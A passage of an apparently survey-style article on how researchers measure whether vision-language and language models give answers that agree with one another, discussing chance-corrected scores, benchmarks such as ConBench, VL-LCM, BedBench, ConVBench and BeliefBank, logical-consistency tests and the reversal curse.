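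Chance depends on the format of the question too. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right, but very few questions that ask for a colour or an object. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which compares language models' answers with their own later judgments of those answers, rescales each raw rate $p$ using the rate expected by chance, $p_0$:

$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Rescaling the score sets chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. For yes/no questions, 75% becomes 0.5, and SAAA's 42.3% on mutual exclusion becomes −0.15. But rescaling doesn't remove the advantage of saying "yes". A model that scores 76% that way still gets 0.52, so the test also needs a balance of "yes" and "no" answers.

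Pairing each question with its opposite provides that balance. *VisualOverload* (2025) does this for questions about crowded scenes and counts a pair as consistent if the two answers are compatible, even if both are wrong. A model that always says "yes" scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50% on average. On average, the models scored 83.3% on questions about the scene as a whole and 60.6% on harder reasoning questions, where some fell below 50%. The paper suggests that those models rely on shortcuts, and favouring one answer is a shortcut that would push scores below 50%.

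However, the drop from 83.3% to 60.6% may mean only that reasoning questions are harder to answer correctly. If a model answers each question in a pair correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, the two answers are compatible with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. This gives 83.3% for an accuracy of about 91% and 60.6% for about 73%.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses a version of this formula to compare vision models with people. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated. The paper therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. In the published counts for Pythia on VQA-Introspect, the answers to the reasoning question and its sub-question were both right or both wrong in 62.9% of pairs, compared with the 56.9% expected from independent errors.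 This gives a kappa of only about 0.14, which confirms that the two answers are weakly connected.

### Larger sets make perfect consistency harder

Perfect consistency falls as sets get larger. If each answer is correct with probability $a$ and errors are independent, the chance of getting all $m$ questions in a set right is $a^m$, which the table shows as a percentage.

| Accuracy | 2 questions | 3 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
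|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49.0 | 34.3 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 81.0 | 72.9 | 59.0 | 34.9 |
| 95% | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 59.9 |

On the logic part of ConVQA, where sets average 3.44 questions, BUTD's accuracy was 70.34% and its perfect consistency was 36.25%. If its errors were independent, its perfect consistency would be about 30%. BUTD's correct answers therefore clustered within sets a little more than chance would predict, which might mean that it connected some of the questions.

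That calculation assumes that every set in the test has 3.44 questions, that all questions are equally hard, and that errors are independent. All three assumptions are doubtful:

- The average of 3.44 comes from the full dataset, while BUTD's score comes from a smaller test set from which crowd workers had removed bad questions. If the remaining sets averaged 2.9 questions, independent errors would account for the whole 36.25%.
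- Sets of different sizes have a higher expected score than sets that all have the average size. At 70% accuracy, an equal mix of sets of two and five questions gives 33%, but sets of 3.5 give 29%.
- Some photographs are easier than others. A model will tend to get all the questions about a clear photograph right, even if it answers each one separately.

The 6-point gap is therefore weak evidence that BUTD's answers were connected. The gap is larger on the common-sense part, where BUTD's accuracy was 60.03%. With about 3.5 questions per set, independent errors would give a consistency score of about 17%, but BUTD scored 26.13%, about 9 points higher. Its raw score was lower than on the logic part, but the larger gap weakens the case that common-sense links made BUTD less consistent, though the same three doubts apply.

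Average consistency is just ordinary accuracy with equal weight for each set, so it avoids the effect of set size. BUTD's average consistency on the logic part was only one point above its accuracy. Unlike perfect consistency, average consistency doesn't distinguish between a model whose errors all fall in a few sets and one that makes a mistake in every set.

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) proposes relative consistency, a measure that separates perfect consistency from accuracy. It considers every way the same number of correct answers could be distributed across the sets, and calculates the share of these arrangements that are no more consistent than the model's own.

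For example, take four photographs with two questions each, and a model that answers four of the eight questions correctly. There are 70 ways to choose which four are correct:

| Photographs with both answers right | Arrangements | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16/70 = 23% |
| 1 | 48 | 64/70 = 91% |
| 2 | 6 | 70/70 = 100% |

All of these models are 50% accurate. The paper notes that the calculation doesn't account for tendencies in models or datasets that make some arrangements more likely than others. A mix of easy and hard photographs would have this effect, so a high relative consistency doesn't prove that a model connects its answers.

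### Does consistency measure understanding better than accuracy?

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a test of "true understanding" must consider how a model's answers relate to each other. Hudson and Manning suggest that consistency may be a better measure of visual understanding than accuracy because it is harder to raise by educated guessing.

The strongest argument for consistency scores is that they can catch failures that accuracy misses, such as the answers that implied one, two and no birds in the same image. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), native speakers of English and Korean answered language questions and altered versions of the same questions. They were highly consistent, even on several tasks where the models were more accurate. The models fell short of that on one of the two kinds of alteration. This suggests that consistency scores measure something people have and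 those models lacked, though each person answered only 30 original questions.

The claim about guessing is weaker. Consistency penalises guesses that don't fit together, but a model can guess consistently. Suppose a model ignores the photograph and answers every question as if it showed one red rose. Whenever its colour answer is right, it also gets "Is it red?", "Is there a rose?" and "Is it white?" right, so its implied accuracy is 100%. Its accuracy would fall once the test included a yellow rose.

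High scores are even easier to get when the measure ignores correctness. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) scores a set of answers by how evenly they are spread over the options, giving 1 if all agree and 0 if all differ. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore scores 1. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* likewise concludes that a model with 100% consistency can't be trusted if its accuracy is very low.

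Low consistency can have more than one explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues interpreted it as a lack of comprehension, but *Tinted Frames* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar test. It takes open questions that a vision-language model answered correctly and asks each one again as a yes/no question and as a multiple-choice question. Three recent models, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V, each failed at least one of the new versions for more than 15% of the GQA questions. Since the models had already answered the open questions correctly, the paper argues that the form of the question is a more likely cause of these failures than a lack of visual understanding.

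Both readings fit the scores, because a correct first answer can come from using the image or from a lucky guess. One way to tell them apart is to ask the open question again about a similar photograph with a different answer. A model that used the image should change its answer, which would suggest that the wording caused its failure on the yes/no version. A model that guessed would probably give the same answer again.

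## Do current vision-language models give answers that agree?

Researchers now often test a vision-language model by asking for the same fact in several formats. For a photograph of a red rose, the open question is "What colour is the rose?". The multiple-choice question offers red, white, yellow and pink, and the yes/no questions take these options one at a time, as in "Is the rose pink?". A model that answers "red" to the open question agrees with itself if it also picks red from the list and answers "yes" for red and "no" for the other three colours.

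This design needs no grammar rules or scene graphs, because a multiple-choice dataset already contains the wrong answers for the "no" questions. But the formats are equivalent only if the list of options contains exactly one right answer. If the rose is orange and orange is not among the four options, a model may pick red as the closest and still answer "orange" to the open question without contradicting itself.

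### ConBench, an early version of the test

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark ConBench. According to *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, which reuses it, ConBench has 1,000 images and 4,000 questions in 19 categories. Each image comes with four prompts about one fact: a true/false question, a multiple-choice question, an open question with a short answer, and a request for a caption.

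One of its scores, ConScore[D], gives credit for an image only if the model answers all three questions correctly. It measures perfect consistency over sets of three questions, so it depends heavily on accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the number of possible answers changed. They also found that closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, were more consistent than open ones, whose weights anyone can download. A copy of the project page for their benchmark, ConBench, lists GPT-4o first on another score, ConScore[C], with 62.2, followed by Qwen-VL-Max (58.4), GPT-4V (55.6) and Gemini Ultra (54.6). The best open model, InternVL-v1.2P-40B, scored 53.7.

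These scores are outdated, since all five models are from 2024 or earlier. Even among those models, a lead for the closed ones on a score such as ConScore[D] could mean only that they were right more often, not that they were more consistent.

### What a multiple-choice answer implies

*Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* proposes the vision-language logical consistency metric (VL-LCM), which scores how well a model's answers agree across question formats and needs no answer key. Suppose a question has options A to D, and exactly one is right. A model that picks C should also answer "yes" when asked whether C is right, and "no" for each of A, B and D. Checking only the "yes" would miss a model that also accepts A. Conversely, a model that accepts only C should pick C from the list.

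Let $M_k$ be the probability that the model gives option $k$ in the multiple-choice question, and $Y_k$ the probability that it gives "yes" when asked about option $k$ alone. The joint yes/no score for option $k$, and the metric itself, are

$$J_k = \sqrt{Y_k \cdot \min_{i \neq k}(1 - Y_i)} \qquad \text{VL-LCM} = \max_k \sqrt{M_k \cdot J_k}$$

The minimum depends only on the rival option that the model rejects least firmly, so the metric penalizes accepting one extra option as much as accepting three. The maximum is taken at the option with the most support from both formats, whether or not it is correct, so the metric needs no answer key.

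The paper calls $Y_k$ the probability for the sufficient condition and the minimum the probability for the necessary condition. In the terms of the red rose example, all four yes/no pairs are necessary conditions of the multiple-choice answer.

The paper publishes real answers that show how the formula works. One question comes from MMMU, a benchmark that covers six academic disciplines, and asks what causes the unusual formations on a mountain papaya. The options are "abiotic", "confused", "biotic" and "normal", and the correct answer is "biotic", meaning that living things cause them. InternVL-3.5-8B picked "biotic" with probability 1. Asked about the options separately, it gave "yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The calculation is as follows:

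1. The "yes" for "biotic" has probability 0.9.
2. The rejections of the other options have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the smallest is 0.5.
3. The joint score for "biotic" is the square root of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.67.
4. The multiple-choice probability is 1, so the combined score is the square root of 0.67, or 0.82. The other options had a multiple-choice probability of 0, so 0.82 is the maximum.

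The table applies the same formula to five models, all of which picked "biotic" in the multiple-choice question.

| Model | "Yes" for abiotic | Confused | Biotic | Normal | Joint score | VL-LCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.0-VL-7B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| InternVL-3.0-8B | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
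| Qwen3.0-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five models would get full marks on an accuracy test, but LLaVA-1.5 accepted three options that can't all be right, and Qwen3.0 rejected every option, including the one it had picked.

The table also shows a weakness of the metric. InternVL-3.0 gave its own answer a probability of 0.5 and still scored 0.81. A model that picked an option with certainty and then gave 0.5 to every yes/no question would score 0.71, although its yes/no answers would contain no information. The published yes/no prompt has the model write down a probability, so the score depends partly on how a model reports uncertainty.

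### Results for eleven open models

The researchers tested 11 open models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters: four versions each of InternVL and Qwen, two of LLaVA, and Gemma 3.0. They chose this size because such models are widely available and cheap to run.

One of the benchmarks, NegBench, tests negation with options that describe what is in a photograph, what is missing from it, or both. The table lists the most accurate model on each benchmark. Joint accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct option has a joint yes/no score above 0.5.

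| Benchmark | Most accurate model | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Joint yes/no accuracy (%) | VL-LCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegBench, COCO photographs | InternVL-3.0-8B | 93.19 | 54.13 | 0.56 |
| NegBench, VOC2007 photographs | InternVL-3.0-8B | 95.37 | 70.34 | 0.69 |
| ConBench, multiple-choice part | Qwen3.0-VL-8B | 76.51 | 21.41 | 0.31 |
| MMMU | InternVL-3.5-8B | 57.73 | 26.45 | 0.34 |

On the COCO part of NegBench, the gap between the two accuracies is 39 points. So in at least 39% of the questions, InternVL-3.0 picked the right option but then either did not clearly accept it or did not clearly reject another option. The best multiple-choice accuracy on this part was about 54% when NegBench came out in 2025, so models have become much better at choosing between options that contain negation, but they are much less reliable at judging the same options one by one.

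Some of the drop from 93% to 54% is unavoidable, because the model must get four yes/no answers right instead of one multiple-choice answer. If InternVL-3.0 answered each yes/no question correctly 86% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 54% of the time. Random guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for a four-option question. The contradictions are real, but the drop overstates how much worse the model is at any single yes/no question.

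Newer versions were not always more consistent. On ConBench, Qwen3.0 had higher multiple-choice accuracy than Qwen2.5, but joint accuracy fell from 39.15% to 21.41%. InternVL's joint accuracy fell from 44.20% to 18.83% between versions 3.0 and 3.5. Gemma 3.0 came seventh in multiple-choice accuracy but first in joint accuracy, at 46.18%. On MMMU, by contrast, the newest Qwen and InternVL models had the highest joint accuracy of their families.

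The paper also classifies the answers to each set of yes/no questions by whether the model accepted no option, one option or several. Models that accepted several options less often tended to have higher VL-LCM, which a weaker bias towards "yes" would produce. The share of sets in which a model rejected every option showed no clear trend.

NaturalBench is designed to control for this lean. Each item pairs two similar photographs with two similar questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph, so a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time. InternVL-3.0 answered 79.80% of single questions correctly, but it got all four photograph-question pairs right in only 36.21% of items. The paper gives 12.5% as the chance of guessing all four, but four independent guesses between two answers would all be right only 6.25% of the time.

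For NaturalBench, the researchers built the multiple-choice part of the test themselves, asking the model which of two questions fits a photograph and which of two photographs fits a question. No model's VL-LCM exceeded 0.49.

### Can agreement stand in for a correct answer?

If agreement between formats predicted correctness, people could use it to choose a model for a task that has no answer key. The researchers checked this by comparing VL-LCM with scores that use the key. F1 in the table combines joint accuracy with multiple-choice accuracy, or with yes/no accuracy on NaturalBench. The last two columns compare the accuracy of the model VL-LCM ranks highest with that of the most accurate model.

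| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with F1 | Accuracy of VL-LCM's top model (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegBench, COCO | 0.83 | 0.96 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| NegBench, VOC2007 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 84.1 | 95.4 |
| ConBench | 0.55 | 0.95 | 70.8 | 76.5 |
| MMMU | 0.54 | 0.92 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| NaturalBench | 0.89 | 0.92 | 78.7 | 79.8 |

The paper bases its case for the metric on the correlation with F1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same yes/no answers determine both VL-LCM and the joint accuracy used to compute F1. The correlation with plain accuracy, a more independent check, is high on NegBench and NaturalBench but only about 0.55 on ConBench and MMMU. With 11 models, a correlation below about 0.60 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

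Choosing a model by VL-LCM would have found the most accurate one on one benchmark and lost little accuracy on NaturalBench. On the VOC2007 part of NegBench, it would have selected Qwen3.0, which was 11 points less accurate than the best model. Someone who cares about reliability as well as accuracy might still prefer the more consistent model, but the metric can't replace an answer key for finding the most accurate one.

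The metric may be more useful for individual answers. The researchers kept only answers whose multiple-choice probability and joint yes/no score were both above 0.5. For models with an average VL-LCM above 0.3, usually more than 80% of these answers were correct. On MMMU, where the best model has 58% accuracy, over 80% would be a clear improvement, though only two of the 11 models pass the 0.3 threshold there. On NegBench, 80% could be worse than trusting the multiple-choice answer. The paper doesn't report how many answers are kept, so the filter's practical value is hard to judge.

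Models can also agree with themselves on a wrong answer, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In one published example, based on a question about an artwork's genre, five of nine models rejected the right statement about the first picture, accepted the wrong one, and then picked the wrong one again when they had to choose between the two.

Three models ranked in the same order on MMMU's test set, whose answers are not public, as on the validation set. But Qwen3.0's VL-LCM on business questions rose from 0.23 to 0.58, and without the answers there is no way to tell whether its accuracy rose too. Measuring agreement is also slow. On MMMU, Gemma 3.0 took an average of 3.4 seconds for a multiple-choice question and 217 seconds for the yes/no questions that go with it.

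### Counting coloured blocks

The coloured-block questions described earlier come from a 2026 benchmark called BedBench. Software generates objects made of 10 to 15 connected blocks and shows each one from two opposite sides. In one task, the model must count the blocks of each colour. In separate tasks, it must give the number of colours, the most common colours and the total number of blocks, all of which follow from the counts for each colour.

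The evaluation covered 12 open models and four closed ones, with 100 objects for each of these tasks. Thirty volunteers each answered one question per task. The table shows accuracy in per cent for people and the closed models.

| Task | People | GPT-5 | Grok-4.20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of every colour | 93.3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Number of colours | 83.3 | 64 | 52 | 66 | 70 |
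| Most common colours | 76.7 | 24 | 29 | 35 | 37 |
| Total number of blocks | 76.7 | 14 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

Gemma4-31B, an open model, did best on the first task, with 7.2%. These figures measure only accuracy. GPT-5 gave the right number of colours far more often than the right counts, which is not a contradiction, since a model can list the right five colours with the wrong numbers beside them.

The test of agreement compared the open models' answers with their own counts, whether or not the counts were right. When asked for an object's most common colours, the models gave answers that matched their counts for only 21.6% of objects. Chance agreement would be 2.4%, so the answers and counts are related, but weakly. The models' answers for the total number of blocks matched the sum of their counts no more often than chance.

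These contradictions could arise because the models can't work out the most common colour from a set of counts, or because they don't use their counts when answering from the image. To separate the two explanations, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 counting examples, which raised its accuracy on the full counts from 3.0% to 68.6%. They then asked it for the most common colours of the objects it had counted perfectly.

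The model was right for 40.8% of these objects when it answered from the images and for 99.4% when it received its own counts as text. The first figure is implied accuracy, so the model contradicted its own correct counts for the other 59%. It could make the inference almost perfectly, but it didn't use its counts when it answered from the images. The test covers one model and one kind of artificial object, but unlike a consistency score alone, it rules out a failure to understand the inference as the cause of the contradictions.

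Other experiments suggest why the counts were so poor before training. Asking about each of the twelve colours separately made little difference. For colours present in the object, 33.2% of the counts were right with separate questions and 32.5% with one question about all the colours. The 3D view mattered more. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the full counts rose from 3.0% to 52.4% when each block appeared as a separate flat tile. Much of the information was also present in the image data that Qwen3.5-27B passes to its language component. A probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal representation, recovered the exact counts from that data for 65.0% of objects.

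BedBench also shows that comparing multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones can be misleading. In one control, the question about the total number of blocks became a five-option question in which the correct option was always the third. Accuracy rose by an average of 39 points across the open models, and Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any images by always choosing the third option. A model that fails the open-ended version but passes the multiple-choice one may therefore have used the layout of the options instead of the picture.

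### Paired questions about photographs

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* uses ordinary photographs and, unlike BedBench, measures agreement for closed models too. Its benchmark, ConVBench, has 686 images with two questions each, usually one yes/no question and one with two options. A vision-language model drafted most of the pairs, and human annotators corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

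One pair of questions about a photograph of a baseball game asks "Has the batter hit the ball?" and whether the ball is flying towards the batter or away. The paper treats the two questions as logically equivalent, but a ball that the batter misses also flies away from him. The prompt for drafting the questions asked for pairs in which the second answer is hard to infer from the first without the image. The paired questions therefore do not strictly imply each other, and some of the disagreements the benchmark counts are not contradictions.

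Consistency on ConVBench is the share of pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. The paper calls the share in which both are right "robust accuracy". The table shows percentages for the four closed models and some of the 15 open ones.

| Model | Both right | Both wrong | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.04 | 5.72 | 76.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.76 | 4.23 | 74.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.13 | 12.04 | 71.17 |
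| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 45.89 | 16.35 | 62.24 |
| InternVL3-14B | 34.50 | 21.61 | 56.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.75 | 20.57 | 53.32 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 4.38 | 57.70 | 62.08 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 3.73 | 23.62 | 27.35 |

Even GPT-4.1 got one question right and the other wrong in 23% of pairs. Most of its lead over the open models comes from higher accuracy rather than a closer connection between its answers. Its figures imply that it answered about 83% of single questions correctly. At that accuracy, two unrelated answers would both be right or both be wrong about 71% of the time, and the measured rate was 77%. If the two questions in a pair are equally hard, Cohen's kappa is about 0.19 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pythia's kappa on VQA-Introspect was 0.14, so by this measure the answers of much stronger models are hardly more connected, though the two tests link their questions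 differently.

The lowest scores in the table probably have another cause. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny's figures imply an accuracy of about 23% on single questions, although random guessing between two answers would be right half of the time. In three of the six categories, LLaVA-1.6-7B never got both answers in a pair right, although guessing would do so for about a quarter of pairs. A model that misunderstands an image would not normally do so much worse than chance. These models more likely answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognise, so their scores are poor evidence about consistency.

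### The strongest closed models

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models all date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published an agreement score for the strongest closed models of 2026. GPT-5, Grok-4.20 and the two Gemini 3 models were tested on BedBench, but the published comparison of models' answers with their own counts covers only the open models.

The results for small open models can't fill this gap. On ConBench, joint accuracy fell by about half from one version of InternVL or Qwen to the next, while multiple-choice accuracy rose, so a model's consistency is a poor guide even to its successor's. The closed models could be tested with the yes/no prompt in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, which asks the model to write out its own probability and so doesn't require access to its weights.

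## Do language models agree with themselves when no image or passage is given?

Questions about a photograph or a SQuAD paragraph come with the evidence for their answers, but a language model asked "What colour is oxygen?" has to answer from what it retained of its training text. A wrong answer may mean that the model misunderstood the question or never learned the fact. A tester can still compare the model's answers to related questions, and a contradiction proves that at least one of them is wrong.

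*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports a real exchange of this kind, in which a question answering system said that oxygen is colourless and then that it is blue. It also said that oxygen is the gas plants produce, and then that the gas plants produce is green. The first two answers conflict less than they seem to, because oxygen gas is colourless and liquid oxygen is pale blue, but this does not explain "green".

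When the correct answers aren't known yet, contradictions may be the only evidence that a model is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for them in forecasts by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%.

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by not answering, since "I don't know" is consistent with any other answer. BeliefBank prevents this by making the model choose between "yes" and "no".

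### BeliefBank: rules about poodles and pines

Kassner and colleagues collected simple sentences about 85 animals and plants, such as "A poodle is a dog", and rules that link the sentences. Each rule has a condition, a conclusion and a weight. In the paper's illustrations, "If X is a dog, X has a tail" has a weight of 0.8 because some dogs have no tail, and "If X is a bird, X is not a fish" has a weight of 1.

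Of the 2,612 rules, 1,836 are implications that the researchers selected by hand from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The other 776 come from 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other, such as dog and bird, with one rule for each direction. The researchers treated neighbouring categories in the hierarchies of ConceptNet and WordNet as exclusive, which is only an approximation.

Their consistency score is $1 - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the conditional violation rate of Li and colleagues. Here $\tau$ is the share of rules that the model breaks, out of those whose condition it accepts.

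The weights play no part in this score. They matter only to the solver that the paper uses to correct the model's answers.

For example, the tested model accepted that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Three rules apply:

- "If X is a tree, X is a plant" holds.
- "If X is a plant, X is not a vertebrate" fails.
- "If X is a vertebrate, X is not a plant" fails.

For these three rules, $\tau$ is 2/3 and consistency is 1/3. The contradiction between "plant" and "vertebrate" counts twice because an exclusion is two rules.

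The model was Macaw, which was trained on about 400,000 question-answer pairs. Without any correction, its consistency over all the sentences was 72.5%, so its answers broke more than a quarter of the rules they triggered.

Macaw's consistency of 72.5% is weak evidence that it connected one fact about an animal to another, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would score almost as high. Such a model would satisfy every implication and violate every exclusion, so its consistency would be 1,836/2,612, or about 70%, if the rules apply in the proportions of the full list. Macaw's answers were close to this pattern. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. One of the false statements it accepted was "A poodle is a bathroom".

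This bias also shows why the choice of questions matters. A test of only true statements about common animals would have given Macaw a nearly perfect score. Such statements probably appear in its training text, while sentences about poodles and bathrooms probably do not.

Macaw also made the opposite mistake. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which Macaw answered "yes" to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but "no" to "Does a sparrow have feet?". These answers contradict each other only because all birds have feet. If the questions were about penguins and flying, the same three answers would be correct.

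### Negation, symmetry and transitivity in ChatGPT

BeliefBank's rules all lead from one statement about a thing to another. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, covered more kinds of link, partly because earlier studies had defined consistency in different ways. Their benchmark uses existing tasks in which a model compares two sentences. Three of its tests concern implied answers:

- **Negation:** if two sentences mean the same, they no longer do when one of them is negated.
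- **Symmetry:** if sentence 1 means the same as sentence 2, then sentence 2 means the same as sentence 1.
- **Transitivity:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

The prompt contains the sentences, so the model doesn't have to remember any facts, but no passage shows how they relate. Jang and colleagues found that none of the language models of the time did well on every test.

In *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) then ran part of the benchmark on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of cases that violated each property, so lower is better. Electra and T5 are older models that were trained on the tasks, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 were given only a prompt. In SNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same, and in WiC, whether a word has the same sense in two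 sentences.

| Property | Task | Electra-large | T5-large | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | MRPC | 77.0 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| Negation | RTE | 17.3 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| Negation | SNLI | 5.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Symmetry | MRPC | 5.3 | 4.2 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Symmetry | RTE | 6.7 | 8.0 | 45.0 | 54.5 |
| Symmetry | SNLI | 6.4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Symmetry | WiC | 7.9 | 6.3 | 20.0 | 6.5 |
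| Transitivity | SNLI | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Transitivity | WiC | 46.5 | 45.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 |

The clearest gain is in transitivity on WiC, where the violation rate fell from about 46% to 12% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. On symmetry, both usually did worse than the older models, except on SNLI. In one example, ChatGPT labeled a sentence about six pepperoni pizzas as having the same meaning as one about six pizzas. When the order was reversed, it labeled their meanings as different because the type of pizza was different.

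Some of these differences are within sampling error. For the larger test sets, Jang and Lukasiewicz used samples of 200 cases, so a rate of 13% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

The negation scores overstate how often models contradict themselves. A model that wrongly judges the two pizza sentences to differ in meaning does not contradict itself if it gives the same judgement after one of them is negated. Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore added a score that counts only cases where the model's original answer was correct. On this score, ChatGPT's violation rates for negation fell to 7.0% on MRPC, 2.1% on RTE and 1.3% on SNLI. Jang and Lukasiewicz credited the human feedback in ChatGPT's training for its handling of negation, but they didn't test this explanation.

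The RTE symmetry scores have a different flaw, because the test wrongly assumes that if sentence 1 does not entail sentence 2, then sentence 2 does not entail sentence 1. For example, "There is a rose" does not entail "There is a red rose", but the second sentence entails the first. Some of the changed answers the test counts as violations may therefore be correct. This probably doesn't explain most of them, since Electra and T5 changed their answers on only 7% to 8% of cases. The assumption does hold for sentences that contradict each other, because contradiction is always symmetric.

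*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) checked that safer version on sentences about mathematics. Language models failed to call 49 pairs contradictory in both orders. That is about 10% of the total, which the paper gives both as 495 pairs and as five times 93, or 465.

ChatGPT's rates also depended on the prompt, though rarely by much. Rewording the instructions made a statistically significant difference in only one comparison, when GPT-4's symmetry violations on RTE fell from 54.5% to 17.0%. Adding two worked examples to ChatGPT's prompt usually made it less consistent. For example, its symmetry violations on WiC rose from 20.0% to 39.5%. GPT-4 did not clearly improve on ChatGPT in 77% of the test scenarios. Jang and Lukasiewicz tested the May and July 2023 versions, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

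### Fact-checking with "and", "or" and "not"

VQA-LOL joined questions about an image with logical words. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, did something similar with factual claims. A model judges whether a claim is true, and its verdicts on longer claims have to follow from its verdicts on the parts. If $f(p)$ is the model's verdict on claim $p$, consistency requires

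$$f(\text{not } p) = \text{not } f(p) \qquad f(p \text{ and } q) = f(p) \text{ and } f(q) \qquad f(p \text{ or } q) = f(p) \text{ or } f(q)$$

The right-hand sides contain the model's own verdicts, not the correct ones. A model that calls "Oslo is in Sweden" true is therefore consistent by this measure if it calls "Oslo is not in Sweden" false, even though both verdicts are wrong.

The three rules are not equally hard to satisfy. A model that gives every claim the same answer, whether "true" or "false", always satisfies the rules for "and" and "or" and always breaks the rule for "not". A model that flips a coin satisfies each rule half of the time. An average over the three kinds of claim can therefore hide the fact that a model gives one fixed answer, which only the score for "not" shows.

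### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

Someone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of the actor Tom Cruise can name her son, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. If both figures cover the same families, GPT-4 could name the parent but not the child in at least 46% of cases.

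Real celebrities are an imperfect test, because the training text mentions Tom Cruise far more often than his mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore also used invented people, in an experiment that *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes in detail:

1. GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no pair could appear in earlier training data.
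2. Some of the people appeared only in sentences that began with the name, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others appeared only in sentences that began with the description.
3. The researchers trained a model further on these sentences and then gave it the other half of each fact first.

The model had seen only sentences about a person that put the name before the description. When given the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. Each description fitted only one person, so the original fact implied the reversed one.

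A model can fail in this way without contradicting itself. If it names Tom Cruise's mother and then answers "I don't know" when asked who her son is, its two answers are compatible. They may be compatible even if it names somebody else, since a mother can have more than one son. The 33% measures how often GPT-4 can use a fact it has learned when the question is reversed, and its rate of contradiction is lower than its rate of failure.

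Some reversals aren't valid. "A rose is a flower" doesn't imply "A flower is a rose", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping only the two names can test whether a model makes a mistake rather than a valid inference. A proper test must also replace the relation with its inverse, such as "mother of" with "child of".

The usual explanation is that most language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. A sentence that starts with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains the model to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. *DiffER* (2026) compares this to a memory that can look up a value from its key but not a key from its value. Consistent with this explanation, Berglund and colleagues found that models can deduce the reversed fact when the original is in the prompt, even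 though they don't do so while learning.

Later experiments support the idea that the training method matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM's accuracy was about 80% and Llama's was 0%. Changing how Llama trained on the new facts raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

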